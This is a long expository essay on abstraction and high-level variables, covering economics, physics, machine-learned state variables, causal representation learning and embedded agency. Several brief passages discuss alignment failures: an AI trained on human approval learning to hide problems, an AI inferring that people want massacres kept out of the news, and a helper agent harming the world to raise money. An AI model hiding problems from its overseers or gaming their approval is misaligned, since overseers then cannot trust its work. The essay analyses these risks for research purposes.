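These theorems rule out an exact representative agent, but an approximate one could still be useful. Kirman thought the representative agent deserved "a decent burial". Its defenders made two practical arguments, that models with varied households were too hard to solve and that they explained little more about the economy as a whole. *When Inequality Matters for Macro and Macro Matters for Inequality* (Ahn, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) sets out both arguments and rejects them. If the second argument were right, the representative agent would be as harmless a simplification as the frictionless plane.

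### Keeping the distribution of wealth

*Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (Krusell and Smith, 1998) provided the best evidence for that argument. In its model, households have different amounts of wealth and move in and out of work at random. To decide how much to save, a household has to forecast wages and interest rates, which depend on the economy's total capital. Total capital depends on how much every household saves, and therefore on the whole distribution of wealth.

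Krusell and Smith found that a household could forecast very accurately from average wealth alone, which they called *approximate aggregation*. In the terms used earlier, average wealth is nearly closed. The booms and slumps in their basic model were also almost identical to those in a model with a single household.

Gorman's condition helps explain why. In this model, most households save nearly the same share of an extra dollar, so moving wealth between them hardly changes total saving. The poorest households save a different share, but they own too little capital to affect the total much.

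Krusell and Smith used economic intuition to choose average wealth and then checked that it worked. Ahn and colleagues developed a method that lets a computer choose the summary. In simplified form, let $g$ be a long list that describes how the distribution of households differs from its usual state. For small disturbances, it changes according to $dg/dt = Cg$, and a price such as the interest rate differs from its usual level by $p = b \cdot g$. The price and its successive rates of change are then

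$$b \cdot g, \qquad bC \cdot g, \qquad bC^2 \cdot g, \qquad \dots$$

Each is a weighted sum over the distribution, and the first few are good candidates for high-level variables because they determine how the price will move in the near future. In Krusell and Smith's model, the first sum is exactly the average wealth, and the later ones add almost nothing. The method also simplifies how the model represents households' decisions. With both simplifications, 30 variables reproduced the behaviour of a 400-variable system almost perfectly.

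Average wealth could no longer stand for individual households when Ahn and colleagues made the households more realistic. They separated money people can spend immediately from wealth that is costly to turn into cash, such as a house, and matched the model to American survey data from 2004. About 28% of the model's households have no spendable savings, though roughly two-thirds of these own something less liquid. Households without spendable savings spend around $200 of an unexpected $500 within three months, compared with an average of about $112 across all households. Someone with a valuable house and an empty bank account therefore raises average wealth but spends extra money as a poor person would.

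In this model, a change in productivity moves total consumption more at first, and for less time, than in a model with one household. The model also fits two facts that economists have struggled to fit together with single-household models: American consumption responds to predictable changes in income, yet it varies much less than income does.

When the average fails, economists can have the computer keep more of the weighted sums instead of tracking every household. This method assumes small disturbances and becomes less accurate as they grow. Economists therefore need to check whether approximate aggregation holds in each model, and a summary that works in ordinary times may not work in a severe crisis.

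Heterogeneous agent models usually assume that people forecast interest rates and other prices by forecasting the entire distribution of households. In *The trouble with rational expectations in heterogeneous agent models*, Moll (2025), who worked on the method with Ahn, argues that this assumption is unrealistic and that economists should replace it. A family deciding how much to save needs some idea of future interest rates, but it can't use the larger description because it has no access to the list $g$ and no computer program to reduce it.

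## Searching for high-level variables by machine

Ahn and colleagues' program chose its own summaries of the wealth distribution, but it started from a complete model of the economy and a price that economists wanted to forecast. Researchers in several fields have tried to automate more of the search. Their methods differ mainly in what people must supply before the search begins.

### Information about distant regions

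Physicists often simplify a system of many similar parts by *renormalisation*. They replace each small region with a few summary variables, treat the summaries as the new parts, and repeat until only what matters over long distances is left. The summary variables have to be chosen, and *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (Koch-Janusz and Ringel, 2017) uses a neural network to choose them.

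The input is a large set of snapshots of the system, with no information about the laws behind them. The researchers pick a small region $V$, ignore a strip around it, and treat everything beyond the strip as the environment $E$. The network computes summaries $H$ from $V$ and is trained to maximize the mutual information $I(H;E)$. Without the strip, the network could score well by recording correlations that die out within a few sites. This method is close to Wentworth's early idea that an abstraction is the information that survives over long distances.

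For example, suppose three magnets each match the direction of the surrounding region 80% of the time, independently of one another. One magnet's direction gives 0.28 bits of information about the region's direction. Whether an odd number of magnets point up gives 0.03 bits. The majority direction gives 0.52 of the 0.59 bits available from all three magnets together, so a search for the best yes-or-no summary should find the majority direction.

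Koch-Janusz and Ringel tried the method on the Ising model, a grid of such magnets in which neighbours tend to align. When the network had one variable to summarise a block of four magnets, it weighted all four equally, as physicists had done since the 1960s. Repeating the procedure gave an estimate of 1.0 ± 0.15 for a quantity whose exact value is 1. The second test used a grid covered in dominoes, where the right variables behave like an electric field that is strong where the dominoes are staggered and zero on average where they form neat columns. The network found this field and ignored irrelevant noise that the researchers had added in a regular pattern. A network trained only to imitate the data learned different variables, so the result depended on what the researchers chose to optimise.

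They could tell that the answers were right because physicists already knew them. Oppenheim, Gazit and Ringel (2026), in *Improving CFT Operators Using Machine Learning*, used a later version of the method to improve on the standard variables. In the systems they studied, the correlation between two sites a distance $r$ apart falls roughly as $r^{-2\Delta}$, and they wanted to estimate $\Delta$. For one variable in a model with three possible values per site, the exact value of $\Delta$ is 0.8. The usual definition of the variable gave 0.838 ± 0.003, and the learned one, which combines 37 sites, gave 0.797 ± 0.002.

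Nobody has a short formula for the learned variables. When Oppenheim and colleagues fitted simple formulas to two of them, one needed about 1,000 parameters and the other drew on 50,000 possible terms, and neither did quite as well as the network. Part of one formula was largest when the magnets at the edge of the patch pointed opposite to those in the middle, which suggests that this part cancels a known source of error.

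*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) points out that the method suits systems that are much the same everywhere. A cell varies from one part to another, and it isn't obvious what "far away" would mean in an economy. A related method looks instead for information that lasts over time, and researchers have used it to recover important features of some biological systems.

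### Counting variables in a video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, started with only a video of a moving object. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, although two variables are enough to describe the state of a swinging pendulum. They first trained a network to predict the next frames from the current ones, passing the information through a narrower middle layer. Each moment of the video then corresponds to a point in the space of that layer's possible activity.

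To count the variables, they measured how the number of points within a distance $r$ of a typical point grows with $r$. If the points lie along a curve, doubling a small $r$ doubles the number. On a surface, the number quadruples, and in $d$ dimensions it grows by a factor of $2^d$. They then used a second network with a middle layer of exactly $d$ numbers, which are the candidate variables.

A double pendulum, with one arm hanging from the end of another, has four variables: the angle and angular velocity of each arm. The program estimated 4.7. The nearest whole number is 5, but Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number, 4, because positions and velocities come in pairs. That rule is sensible, but it relies on physics that the program didn't find in the video. *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) describes versions with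 more physics built in, which return 4 directly.

Forecasts that passed through the four variables still showed a recognisable pendulum long after forecasts through 64 or 8,192 numbers had become unusable. But according to Columbia Engineering (2022), only two of the four loosely matched anything familiar, the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, and nothing fitted well. The program also gave counts for systems where nobody knows the correct number of variables, such as 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. Each time the team restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different.

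Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, explain why the variables change. They criticise methods that rebuild the picture, because much of what is in a picture has nothing to do with how the object moves. Their own method turns a short stretch of video $X$ and the stretch one frame later $Y$ into short lists $Z_X$ and $Z_Y$, and minimises

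$$I(X;Z_X) + I(Y;Z_Y) - \beta\, I(Z_X;Z_Y)$$

The last term rewards variables that predict their own future, much as closure requires. A variable that never changes is also closed, but the term does not reward it because it carries no information. With real videos of a single pendulum, the predictive information rose until the list of variables had two entries, then levelled off. These corresponded smoothly to the angle and the angular velocity.

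But any smooth, reversible relabelling of the two variables would predict equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer angle and velocity to some stranger pair. This supports only part of Wentworth's claim that we don't get to choose the ontology. The pendulum determines how many variables are needed and what information they contain together, but not how to divide it between them. Martini and colleagues also confirmed their result against the known angle and velocity. They acknowledge that this check isn't available for an unfamiliar system, which leaves indirect ones such as forecasting in new conditions.

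The variables are easier to identify if a program also learns how each one relates to something measurable. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) gives the example of a spreading cloud of particles. A program might find a hidden variable $Z$ that obeys $dZ/dt \propto -Z^2$, but it is hard to tell from this equation alone what $Z$ is. If the program also learns that the density at position $x$ is proportional to $e^{-Zx^2}$, anyone who knows the bell curve can see that $Z$ measures how narrow the cloud is.

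### Discarding parameters that barely matter

When researchers already have a detailed model, they can simplify it by finding out which parts of it affect the predictions. Suppose an enzyme converts a substance at the rate

$$v = \frac{VS}{K+S}$$

where $S$ is the concentration of the substance. With $V = 100$ and $K = 1{,}000$, a concentration of 10 gives a rate of 0.990. Doubling both $V$ and $K$ gives 0.995. If an experimenter measures only low concentrations, the data fix the ratio $V/K$ quite precisely and reveal almost nothing else. The ratio is a *stiff* combination of parameters, and changing $V$ and $K$ together is a *sloppy* one.

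For a model with many parameters, researchers compute how much each prediction $y_k$ changes with each parameter $\theta_\mu$ and collect the results in a table, the Fisher information matrix. If all the measurements are equally precise, its entries are proportional to

$$g_{\mu\nu} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial \theta_\mu}\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial \theta_\nu}$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are combinations of parameters, and the eigenvalues rank them from stiff to sloppy. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) found that the eigenvalues of models from many fields span an enormous range. Measuring a combination whose eigenvalue is $10^{10}$ times smaller than another's takes about $10^{10}$ times as much data. Most of the parameters in the detailed model of the frog-embryo oscillator could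 compensate for one another, as they would in a sloppy model.

Machta and colleagues also showed how this arises. In one model, particles on a line stay put or hop to one of the six nearest sites, with a parameter for each of the seven possibilities. An observer can measure all seven parameters equally well after one step, but after several steps three combinations dominate: whether the number of particles is growing, how fast they drift, and how fast they spread out. These are the quantities in the standard equation for diffusion. In a version of the Ising model with 13 parameters, the two that stay important at large scales correspond to temperature and the applied magnetic field. Neither model is sloppy to someone who sees every detail, so the simplicity depends on the scale of the observations.

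*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes turning this into a simpler model by changing the parameters along the sloppiest direction until the model reaches an extreme. In the enzyme example, $V$ and $K$ grow together without limit, and the formula becomes $v = (V/K)S$, with the ratio $V/K$ as its only parameter. The researcher refits the simpler model and repeats the process until the model no longer matches the data. *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting* (2025) applies this to an ecological model, which still fitted after losing six parameters but no longer reproduced one of its variables after losing a seventh. Tracing the path to each extreme takes a lot of calculation, but for some parameters of models with fast and slow parts, *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026) derives the simpler model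 directly from how the fast parts settle.

This method has the clearest test of the four, because anyone can compare the simplified model's predictions with the original's. But it can only prune an existing model, and the result is valid only for the chosen predictions. At a concentration of 1,000, for example, the two versions of the enzyme give rates of 50 and 67, so the discarded combination matters a great deal there.

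### Recovering causes

The methods described so far look for variables that predict. *Causal representation learning* aims to recover the hidden causes behind data such as images, and how those causes affect one another.

Prediction alone can't identify the underlying variables. Suppose two independent hidden causes, $a$ and $b$, follow bell curves of the same width, and you measure $x_1 = a + b$ and $x_2 = a - b$. The measurements are also independent and follow bell curves, so you can't tell from the data whether the causes are $a$ and $b$ or $x_1$ and $x_2$. If an experiment doubles the spread of $a$ alone, the measurements become correlated. If you know that the experiment changed only one cause, you can then work out which pair is real.

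von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove a general result of this kind. It allows almost any relation between the causes and almost any way of turning them into data, and nobody has to know which cause each experiment altered. But it makes several demands:

- The researcher knows how many causes there are.
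- The data determine the causes exactly, without noise, in the same way in every experiment.
- Every cause is the target of two different interventions, each of which changes it alone and cuts it off completely from its usual influences.

Under these conditions and some technical ones, a model that fits all the experiments recovers the causes and the arrows between them. It doesn't determine the order of the causes or the scale of each one. The scale may be stretched unevenly, so equal steps in a recovered variable may not correspond to equal steps in the real cause.

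Biologists can rarely arrange this. A drug usually weakens a gene's normal controls without removing them, and *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) notes that experiments on cells seldom intervene on every hidden variable. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie et al., 2025) allows partial interventions that affect several causes at once. But its method needs more varied conditions, at least 11 for five causes and usually more, and it recovers some causes only mixed with the things that influence them. The paper tests the theory in simulations.

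The best test on a real system so far is discouraging. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a tunnel with a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The five causes to recover from the pictures were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A simple network trained with the true values could read all five, so the pictures contained the necessary information. None of the three methods they tried recovered the causes consistently without those values. One scored 0.89 out of 1 on simulated pictures but 0.29 on real ones, probably because of noise in the light and the camera.

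A method can also find the right information but divide it wrongly among its variables. In *CausalVerse* (2025), a set of realistic simulations, one method's variables together captured 97% of the variation in the true causes, but scored only 0.43 when each was matched with a single cause. That method wasn't designed to separate the causes, however. Scores like these should also be read with care, because *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that every common measure of success fails in at least one ordinary setting.

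### The pragmascope

Wentworth would like a general instrument that needs neither a model nor a list of interventions. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he calls it a *pragmascope*. Its user would train a neural network on the environment they want to understand, find the structures inside the network that correspond to natural abstractions in that environment, and then translate those structures into a form that people can read.

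Engineers can do the first step, but nobody can yet do the second in general. Researchers can look inside a network for a variable they already know, as Martini and colleagues did with the angle of the pendulum, but the pragmascope has to work when nobody knows what is there. John Wentworth hopes for a "grand theorem" that would identify which structures in a trained network will tend to match the world's natural abstractions, a problem he describes as wide open in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. Ideally, the theorem would make it possible to work out how a network represents patterns in its environment without knowing the patterns first.

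Looking for one unit per variable is unlikely to work. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found that physical quantities become readable partway through large video networks, but that the networks don't store them as separate variables the way a physics simulator does. Sparse autoencoders don't solve the problem either, because the features they find need not be unique, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses.

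Wentworth expects the theorem to need something like singular learning theory, which studies how the shape of a network's error function affects what it learns. One reply to his 2025 update objects that the basic theory describes an ideal learner that considers every possible network, whereas real training makes small local changes. The time such training takes to find a solution grows exponentially with the number of parts that must be in place together before any of them helps. For a solution with 1,000 parts, that number is 1,000 if the parts are useless until all are in place, but 50 if they help in groups of 50. A theorem that ignored this might predict structures that no real network would learn.

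### Handing the search to an AI system

A capable AI system might need none of these procedures and could instead propose variables as a human scientist does, from background knowledge and a few experiments. Wentworth doubts that this would remove the bottleneck, at least for research on AI alignment. People who delegate this research to an AI, he says, are like the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. A better expert wouldn't help much, because the client doesn't understand what is wrong with the request. Wentworth adds that training an AI on human approval rewards it for hiding problems. He expects the main limit to remain people's ability to tell real progress from plausible rubbish.

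For many high-level variables, though, recognising a good one is much easier than finding it. The learned variables of Oppenheim and colleagues are a documented example. No physicist would have written them down by hand, yet anyone can see that they give estimates closer to the exact values. Even without the exact values, the improvement would be detectable, because a better variable's estimates change less with grid size. But these variables are a better way to measure a quantity that physicists already had. The unidentified variables of the double pendulum are more novel and were useful for forecasting, but they didn't teach anybody any physics.

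Both cases count against a strong version of Wentworth's claim, because people could recognise useful variables they didn't understand. Variables that people can understand should be even easier to check. Once somebody suggests integral feedback, a biologist who would never have thought of it can test it with experiments like those of Alon and colleagues. An AI system that proposed such ideas could save years of work even if most of them were wrong.

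His claim is stronger for questions with no agreed test, such as what a person wants or which part of a cell is its model of the world. His own search for a world model in *E. coli* shows the danger, because far too many solutions fitted his definition. A more powerful searcher using the same definition would have returned one of those solutions sooner, and that solution would have passed the only test he had written down.

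## Agents that must model a world larger than themselves

The programs that found variables for magnets and pendulums analyzed them from outside, on computers with room for all the data. A person, an animal or a robot can't study the whole world this way, because each is a very small physical part of the world it has to predict.

Most theories of rational choice leave this out. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the usual assumptions with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. His mind is big enough to hold the whole game, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change, and her own decision is just another fact about that world. Demski and Garrabrant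 call agents like her *embedded* and list four ways they differ from Alexei:

- They have no sharply defined channels for input and output.
- They are smaller than their environment.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- They consist of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

The best-developed theory of an agent like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, favours the simpler ones, rules out those that conflict with what it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant accept idealised theories, but they object that AIXI succeeds by being much bigger than any world it deals with, so it can't show how an agent smaller than its world could succeed.

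### More states than a memory can hold

Suppose a world consists of 100 facts, each either true or false. It can be in $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$. An agent with 20 bits of memory can be in only $2^{20}$ memory states, or about a million. Whatever rule the agent uses to turn experience into memories, each memory state has to stand for $2^{80}$ states of the world on average, or about $10^{24}$. So the agent has to abstract, and can choose only which differences between states to keep. Even if it just remembers 20 of the 100 facts, there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to pick them.

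This count assumes the facts are independent. If they came in 20 groups of five, with each group always all true or all false, 20 bits would record them all perfectly. Wentworth allows for such cases but doubts the real world is one of them, since no short description could locate every atom in the streets of New York.

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) adds two limits besides memory, since any physical agent can do only so much computing and take in only so much information at a time. The agent's memory is also part of the world. An exact record of those 20 bits would fill the memory.

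An agent's being smaller than its world also undermines the standard theory of learning. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts probability towards the ones that predict best. Many of the theory's guarantees assume *realizability*, meaning that the true hypothesis is on the list. An agent that can't store even one complete description of its world can't count on that assumption.

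Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 400 flips, having 20 more heads than tails is ordinary and gives odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. The odds never settle, and later flips can swing them just as far the other way.

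The reasoner's predictions suffer much less. If it starts with even odds, its total error never exceeds the better hypothesis's by more than one bit, however many times the coin is flipped. But its belief about the coin's bias, which it can't observe directly, goes wrong. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, estimates of hidden variables and causal structure may be bad. An agent in a large world could therefore forecast almost as well as its hypotheses allow and still have the wrong high-level variables.

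### Keeping what matters for the task

The usual advice is that a small agent should model only the differences that matter for its goals. Suppose an action can lead to three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 2 points, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The expected score is 1. An agent that cares only about the expected score can use a simpler model in which the second outcome always happens, because its expected score is also 1. Researchers call two models *value equivalent* if they give the same expected score for every combination of goal and way of acting in a chosen set.

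If the agent also has a second goal, for which the outcomes are worth 1, 0 and 1, the true expected score is 0.5, but the simple model gives 0. Only the true probabilities give the right answer for both goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) cites a general version of this result: when there are enough goals and ways of acting, and they differ sufficiently, only one model is adequate.

How much an agent can leave out therefore depends on how many different things it may want to do. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of someone cycling to meet a friend. When a tyre goes flat, the immediate goal becomes repairing the bicycle, and parts that the rider had been ignoring start to matter. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) reports that AI systems built to act, such as the game-playing program MuZero, have moved from models that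 can redraw the whole scene to ones that keep only what affects their choices. However, *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) notes that a model can contain a relevant variable and still wrongly predict how that variable will change.

A versatile agent can't leave much out of its model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an observer can reconstruct how such an agent's environment works from the actions it chooses for many different goals. The reconstruction is more accurate when the agent can handle longer sequences of steps. An agent that pursues only one-step goals may reveal almost nothing about its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and to agents that partly randomise their choices, although the reconstruction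 is less accurate when they randomise.

These theorems assume the agent is competent at a wide range of goals. In a world of 100 independent facts, an agent with 20 bits of memory can't be competent at every goal those facts could matter for, so it has to specialise or get some things wrong.

### How people simplify a maze

People seem to make this kind of choice each time they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that someone planning a route through a maze picks out a set of obstacles $c$, ignores the rest, and works out the best plan $\pi_c$ for the simplified maze. The value of the simplification is

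$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan works in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles considered. Suppose that each extra step also costs one point. An obstacle is worth considering if ignoring it would lead to a detour of four steps, but not if ignoring it would leave the plan unchanged.

In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes on a screen. Each maze had fixed walls in the middle and seven other obstacles, all visible from the start. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula would include.

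To check whether people had simply noticed whatever was near their route, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some very important obstacles were far from the best path. For example, an obstacle may block an apparent shortcut, so a planner has to notice it to choose a route that goes nowhere near it. This time, people had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze. They remembered the distant but important obstacles better than the irrelevant ones.

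Two control groups didn't have to plan. One saw the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and the other followed markers along an earlier participant's route. The formula still helped explain the planners' memories after Ho and colleagues controlled for what these groups remembered. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and the formula helped predict which ones people would look at and for how long.

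The planning experiments involved 825 people. Ho and colleagues fitted a more flexible version of the model, in which people can revise their simplification while planning. It accounted for 30% to 87% of the variation between obstacles, depending on the measure. They also compared it with ten other explanations, such as distance from the goal. On each of nine measures, removing their model from the combined analysis caused the largest or second-largest loss of accuracy.

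This is good evidence that people keep what matters for the task, but Ho and colleagues deliberately leave open how people find the right simplification. Seven obstacles allow 128 possible sets, and planning with each set and comparing the results would take much longer than planning once with all seven. People must use some shortcut, which the experiments don't reveal. The obstacles also came as separate shapes, so participants didn't have to work out what the candidate variables were.

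### When learning never finishes

A good simplification of a maze stays useful until the end of the task, but a simplification of a larger world may not. Khurram Javed set out the *big world hypothesis* in a talk described by Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute. The hypothesis is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way of acting. Javed and Richard Sutton published a paper on it in 2024.

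Suppose the 100 facts are spread over five districts, with 20 in each, and the agent needs only the facts about the district it is in. It can store everything it needs in 20 bits if it overwrites its memory every time it enters a new district. An agent that stopped learning after the first district would remember nothing useful in the other four. On this view, a small agent should keep adapting even if the world as a whole never changes.

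Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, express this mathematically by putting the agent inside its environment. The environment is something like the Game of Life, whose grid can run any program. The agent is a finite region of the grid, so there is always some behaviour it is too small to produce. They also prove that an agent is worse off if it stops learning, but this result depends on the goal they give it. They reward the agent for behaviour that is complex but easier to predict given its past, and in their practical version, an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. An agent rewarded only for staying in one district could stop learning with no loss.

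Some variables will be useful in every district, even if others change from place to place. A small agent has a particular reason to look for the shared variables because they save it from learning everything again. The variation between places therefore may not weaken the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### The smallest model that an agent can't tell from the world

An agent's goals may change, so it helps to know how far a model can shrink without relying on them. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) consider this question for someone who wants to test an AI system in a simulated world before releasing it. The simulation can differ from the real world as long as each observation has the same probability in both after every possible sequence of actions.

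Suppose a robot has a red button and a blue button. The red button rings a bell only if the robot has pressed the blue one an odd number of times. The machine behind the buttons might have thousands of parts, but a simulation needs only two states, odd and even. You can shrink a model this way by merging states that, whatever the robot does, give the same chances of each observation and pass the row-adding test for Markov chains.

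Merging states can get stuck before reaching the smallest possible model. Rosas and colleagues show that this doesn't happen if the model's states depend only on what the agent has done and seen so far. Every such model shrinks to the same smallest one, which treats two histories as the same state when they lead to the same predictions whatever the agent does next. This extends Shalizi and Moore's macrostates to agents that act.

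Even smaller models sometimes exist, but they may have to assign negative "probabilities" to their own states. These models still give correct probabilities for everything the agent sees, but nobody can interpret their states as ways the world might be. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for every purpose, because the most compact ones can be the hardest to understand.

Their smallest predictive model comes close to what Wentworth hopes for, because the agent's actions and observations determine it without anyone choosing the variables. But it keeps every difference the agent could ever detect. If all 100 facts can affect what the agent sees, the model must track all 100, and the agent has only 20 bits. A tester outside the simulation can use a computer larger than the agent, but the agent still has to decide what to drop.

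### Wentworth's claim about embedded agents

In 2019 Wentworth claimed that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, and that a good theory of abstraction would probably solve them along the way. He offered this as an intuition, without proof. Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four areas, and the claim is more convincing for some than for others.

An agent smaller than the world needs to know which questions its world model can answer, how to translate a question about the world into one about the model, and how to combine several models. For example, a construction crew may need both a street map and a map of water mains to decide where to dig. Demski and Garrabrant say that standard probability theory has no good account of how to move between models at different levels, especially when the models contradict each other.

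An agent could know the exact laws and starting conditions of its world and still be unable to work out what follows from them. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*, and this part of the area has little to do with leaving things out. For example, the definition of π is short and complete, but someone without time to calculate a distant digit can only give each possible digit a probability of about one in ten. The best-known theory of such beliefs is *logical induction*, which Garrabrant helped develop and which doesn't rely on a theory of abstraction.

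*Decisions* cause trouble because an embedded agent may be able to predict its own choice. Suppose an agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what it will get. If it proves that taking the \$5 would leave it with more, it takes the \$5. Otherwise, it takes the \$10. Consider the statement "If I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get \$0."

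If the agent proved this statement, it would take the \$5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, if you can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, you can prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent will therefore find the proof and take the \$5.

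The agent can avoid the trap by intervening on its model. If the model has a variable for which bill the agent takes, the agent can set that variable to \$10 and see that it would get \$10. Wentworth therefore wants a theory in which changes to an agent's causal model of its own actions match changes in the world, much as causal abstraction requires. The agent also has to recognise which parts of the world depend on its decision.

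This second requirement is harder than it sounds. Suppose two identical robots each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If a robot's model has a variable that represents only its own act, the robot should refuse to cooperate, because refusing earns more whatever the other does. If the variable represents the decision that both programs produce, the robot should cooperate and get 3 points instead of 1. Both models are causal and leave out detail. Wentworth says the problem of copies can wait for a later theory of decisions, built on top of a theory of abstraction. But then a theory of abstraction won't by itself settle what the robots should do.

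*Self-improvement* requires an agent to trust a future version of itself that knows more than it does. People manage this partly by abstraction. Demski and Garrabrant point out that you might plan a driving route before visiting a new city but not every step, because you trust yourself to work out the details later. Löb's theorem again poses a logical obstacle. If an agent trusts its future self because it trusts everything its own reasoning can prove, the agent is inconsistent. Including more detail wouldn't help. Wentworth accepts that some problems in this area don't involve abstraction, but he expects them to be easier. That is doubtful here, since Löb published his theorem in 1955 and the solutions that Demski and Garrabrant report cover only limited kinds of agent.

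*Subsystems* are a problem because parts of an agent can have goals of their own. An agent that wants to save the world might create a helper to raise money, and the helper might damage the world to raise more. To notice this, the agent has to find other agents inside a physical system, including inside itself. Wentworth considers this essential, and it is the same problem he met in bacteria and neural networks. The claim fits this case well, but the general method it requires doesn't exist yet.

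### Wanting things that exist only in a model

An agent's goals also depend on its abstractions. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth notes that people mostly care about things they can't observe directly. You may want a stranger to be happy, not just to look happy, even if you will never meet them and can't find out whether they are. Happiness, trees and other people are all hidden variables, which you infer from what you see and hear.

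Suppose an AI system tries to learn what you want by showing you pictures of possible worlds and asking you to rank them. If a massacre is taking place somewhere remote and the pictures don't show it, you will rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If the pictures do show mass graves, usually in news reports, you will rank the world low. The system may conclude that you want massacres to stay out of the news.

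It is hard to apply the obvious remedy of making the system care about what is really happening when some of the variables in a person's model correspond to nothing real. Someone might want ghosts to be happy, and an AI that knows there are no ghosts can't tell from the wish alone what to do. Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that uses the person's model may make bad predictions, but the person's goals may not be defined in the AI's own model.

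Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would help with a concept such as "tree" if that concept is a natural latent for both the person and the AI and the two make the same predictions. The theorem does not apply to ghosts, because the person and the AI make different predictions.

In a reply to the post, Demski argued against imposing such a correspondence from outside. People have often found that something they cared about wasn't real, and they have opinions about how to adjust. He thinks an AI should learn which adjustments people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who burns incense for ghosts and learns that ghosts aren't real might stop, or might find that they cared about honouring the dead.

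Demski also thinks an AI should learn what people consider good reasons to believe things. Otherwise it might make plans based on beliefs that people have no reason to trust, such as that the moon is made of cheese. Wentworth said this made a lot of sense, and it made him lean more towards the view that a solution to the pointers problem should specify when a person would defer to the AI's model and how to translate between that model and the person's own.

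### Goals after a change of ontology

The same difficulty can arise within a single agent when it defines its goal in terms of the things in its ontology and then replaces that ontology with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

An agent can sometimes change its model of the world without changing its goals. Someone in 1800 who believed that heat was a fluid could want a room at 20 °C, and learning about molecules wouldn't affect that wish. But a wish to fill the room with the heat fluid would no longer make sense. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that human values have survived so many discoveries in physics because everything people care about seems to be high-level, so people can completely revise their view of the low level and still want the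 same things. They would like to know what happens when the high level changes too.

Suppose a cleaning robot's map shows two rooms, and its goal is to keep the left one clean. If it discovers that the left room is really two small rooms, it can clean both, because the old variable is a function of the new ones. But suppose it instead discovers a middle room, which its sensors had sometimes recorded as left and sometimes as right. The middle room could count fully towards the goal, count for half or not count at all. All three versions fit the old goal in the rooms the robot had identified correctly, and a better map won't help the robot choose between them. The right choice depends on why the owner wanted the left room clean, which supports Demski's view that people's own preferences have to guide the translation.

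### Forecasts that change what they predict

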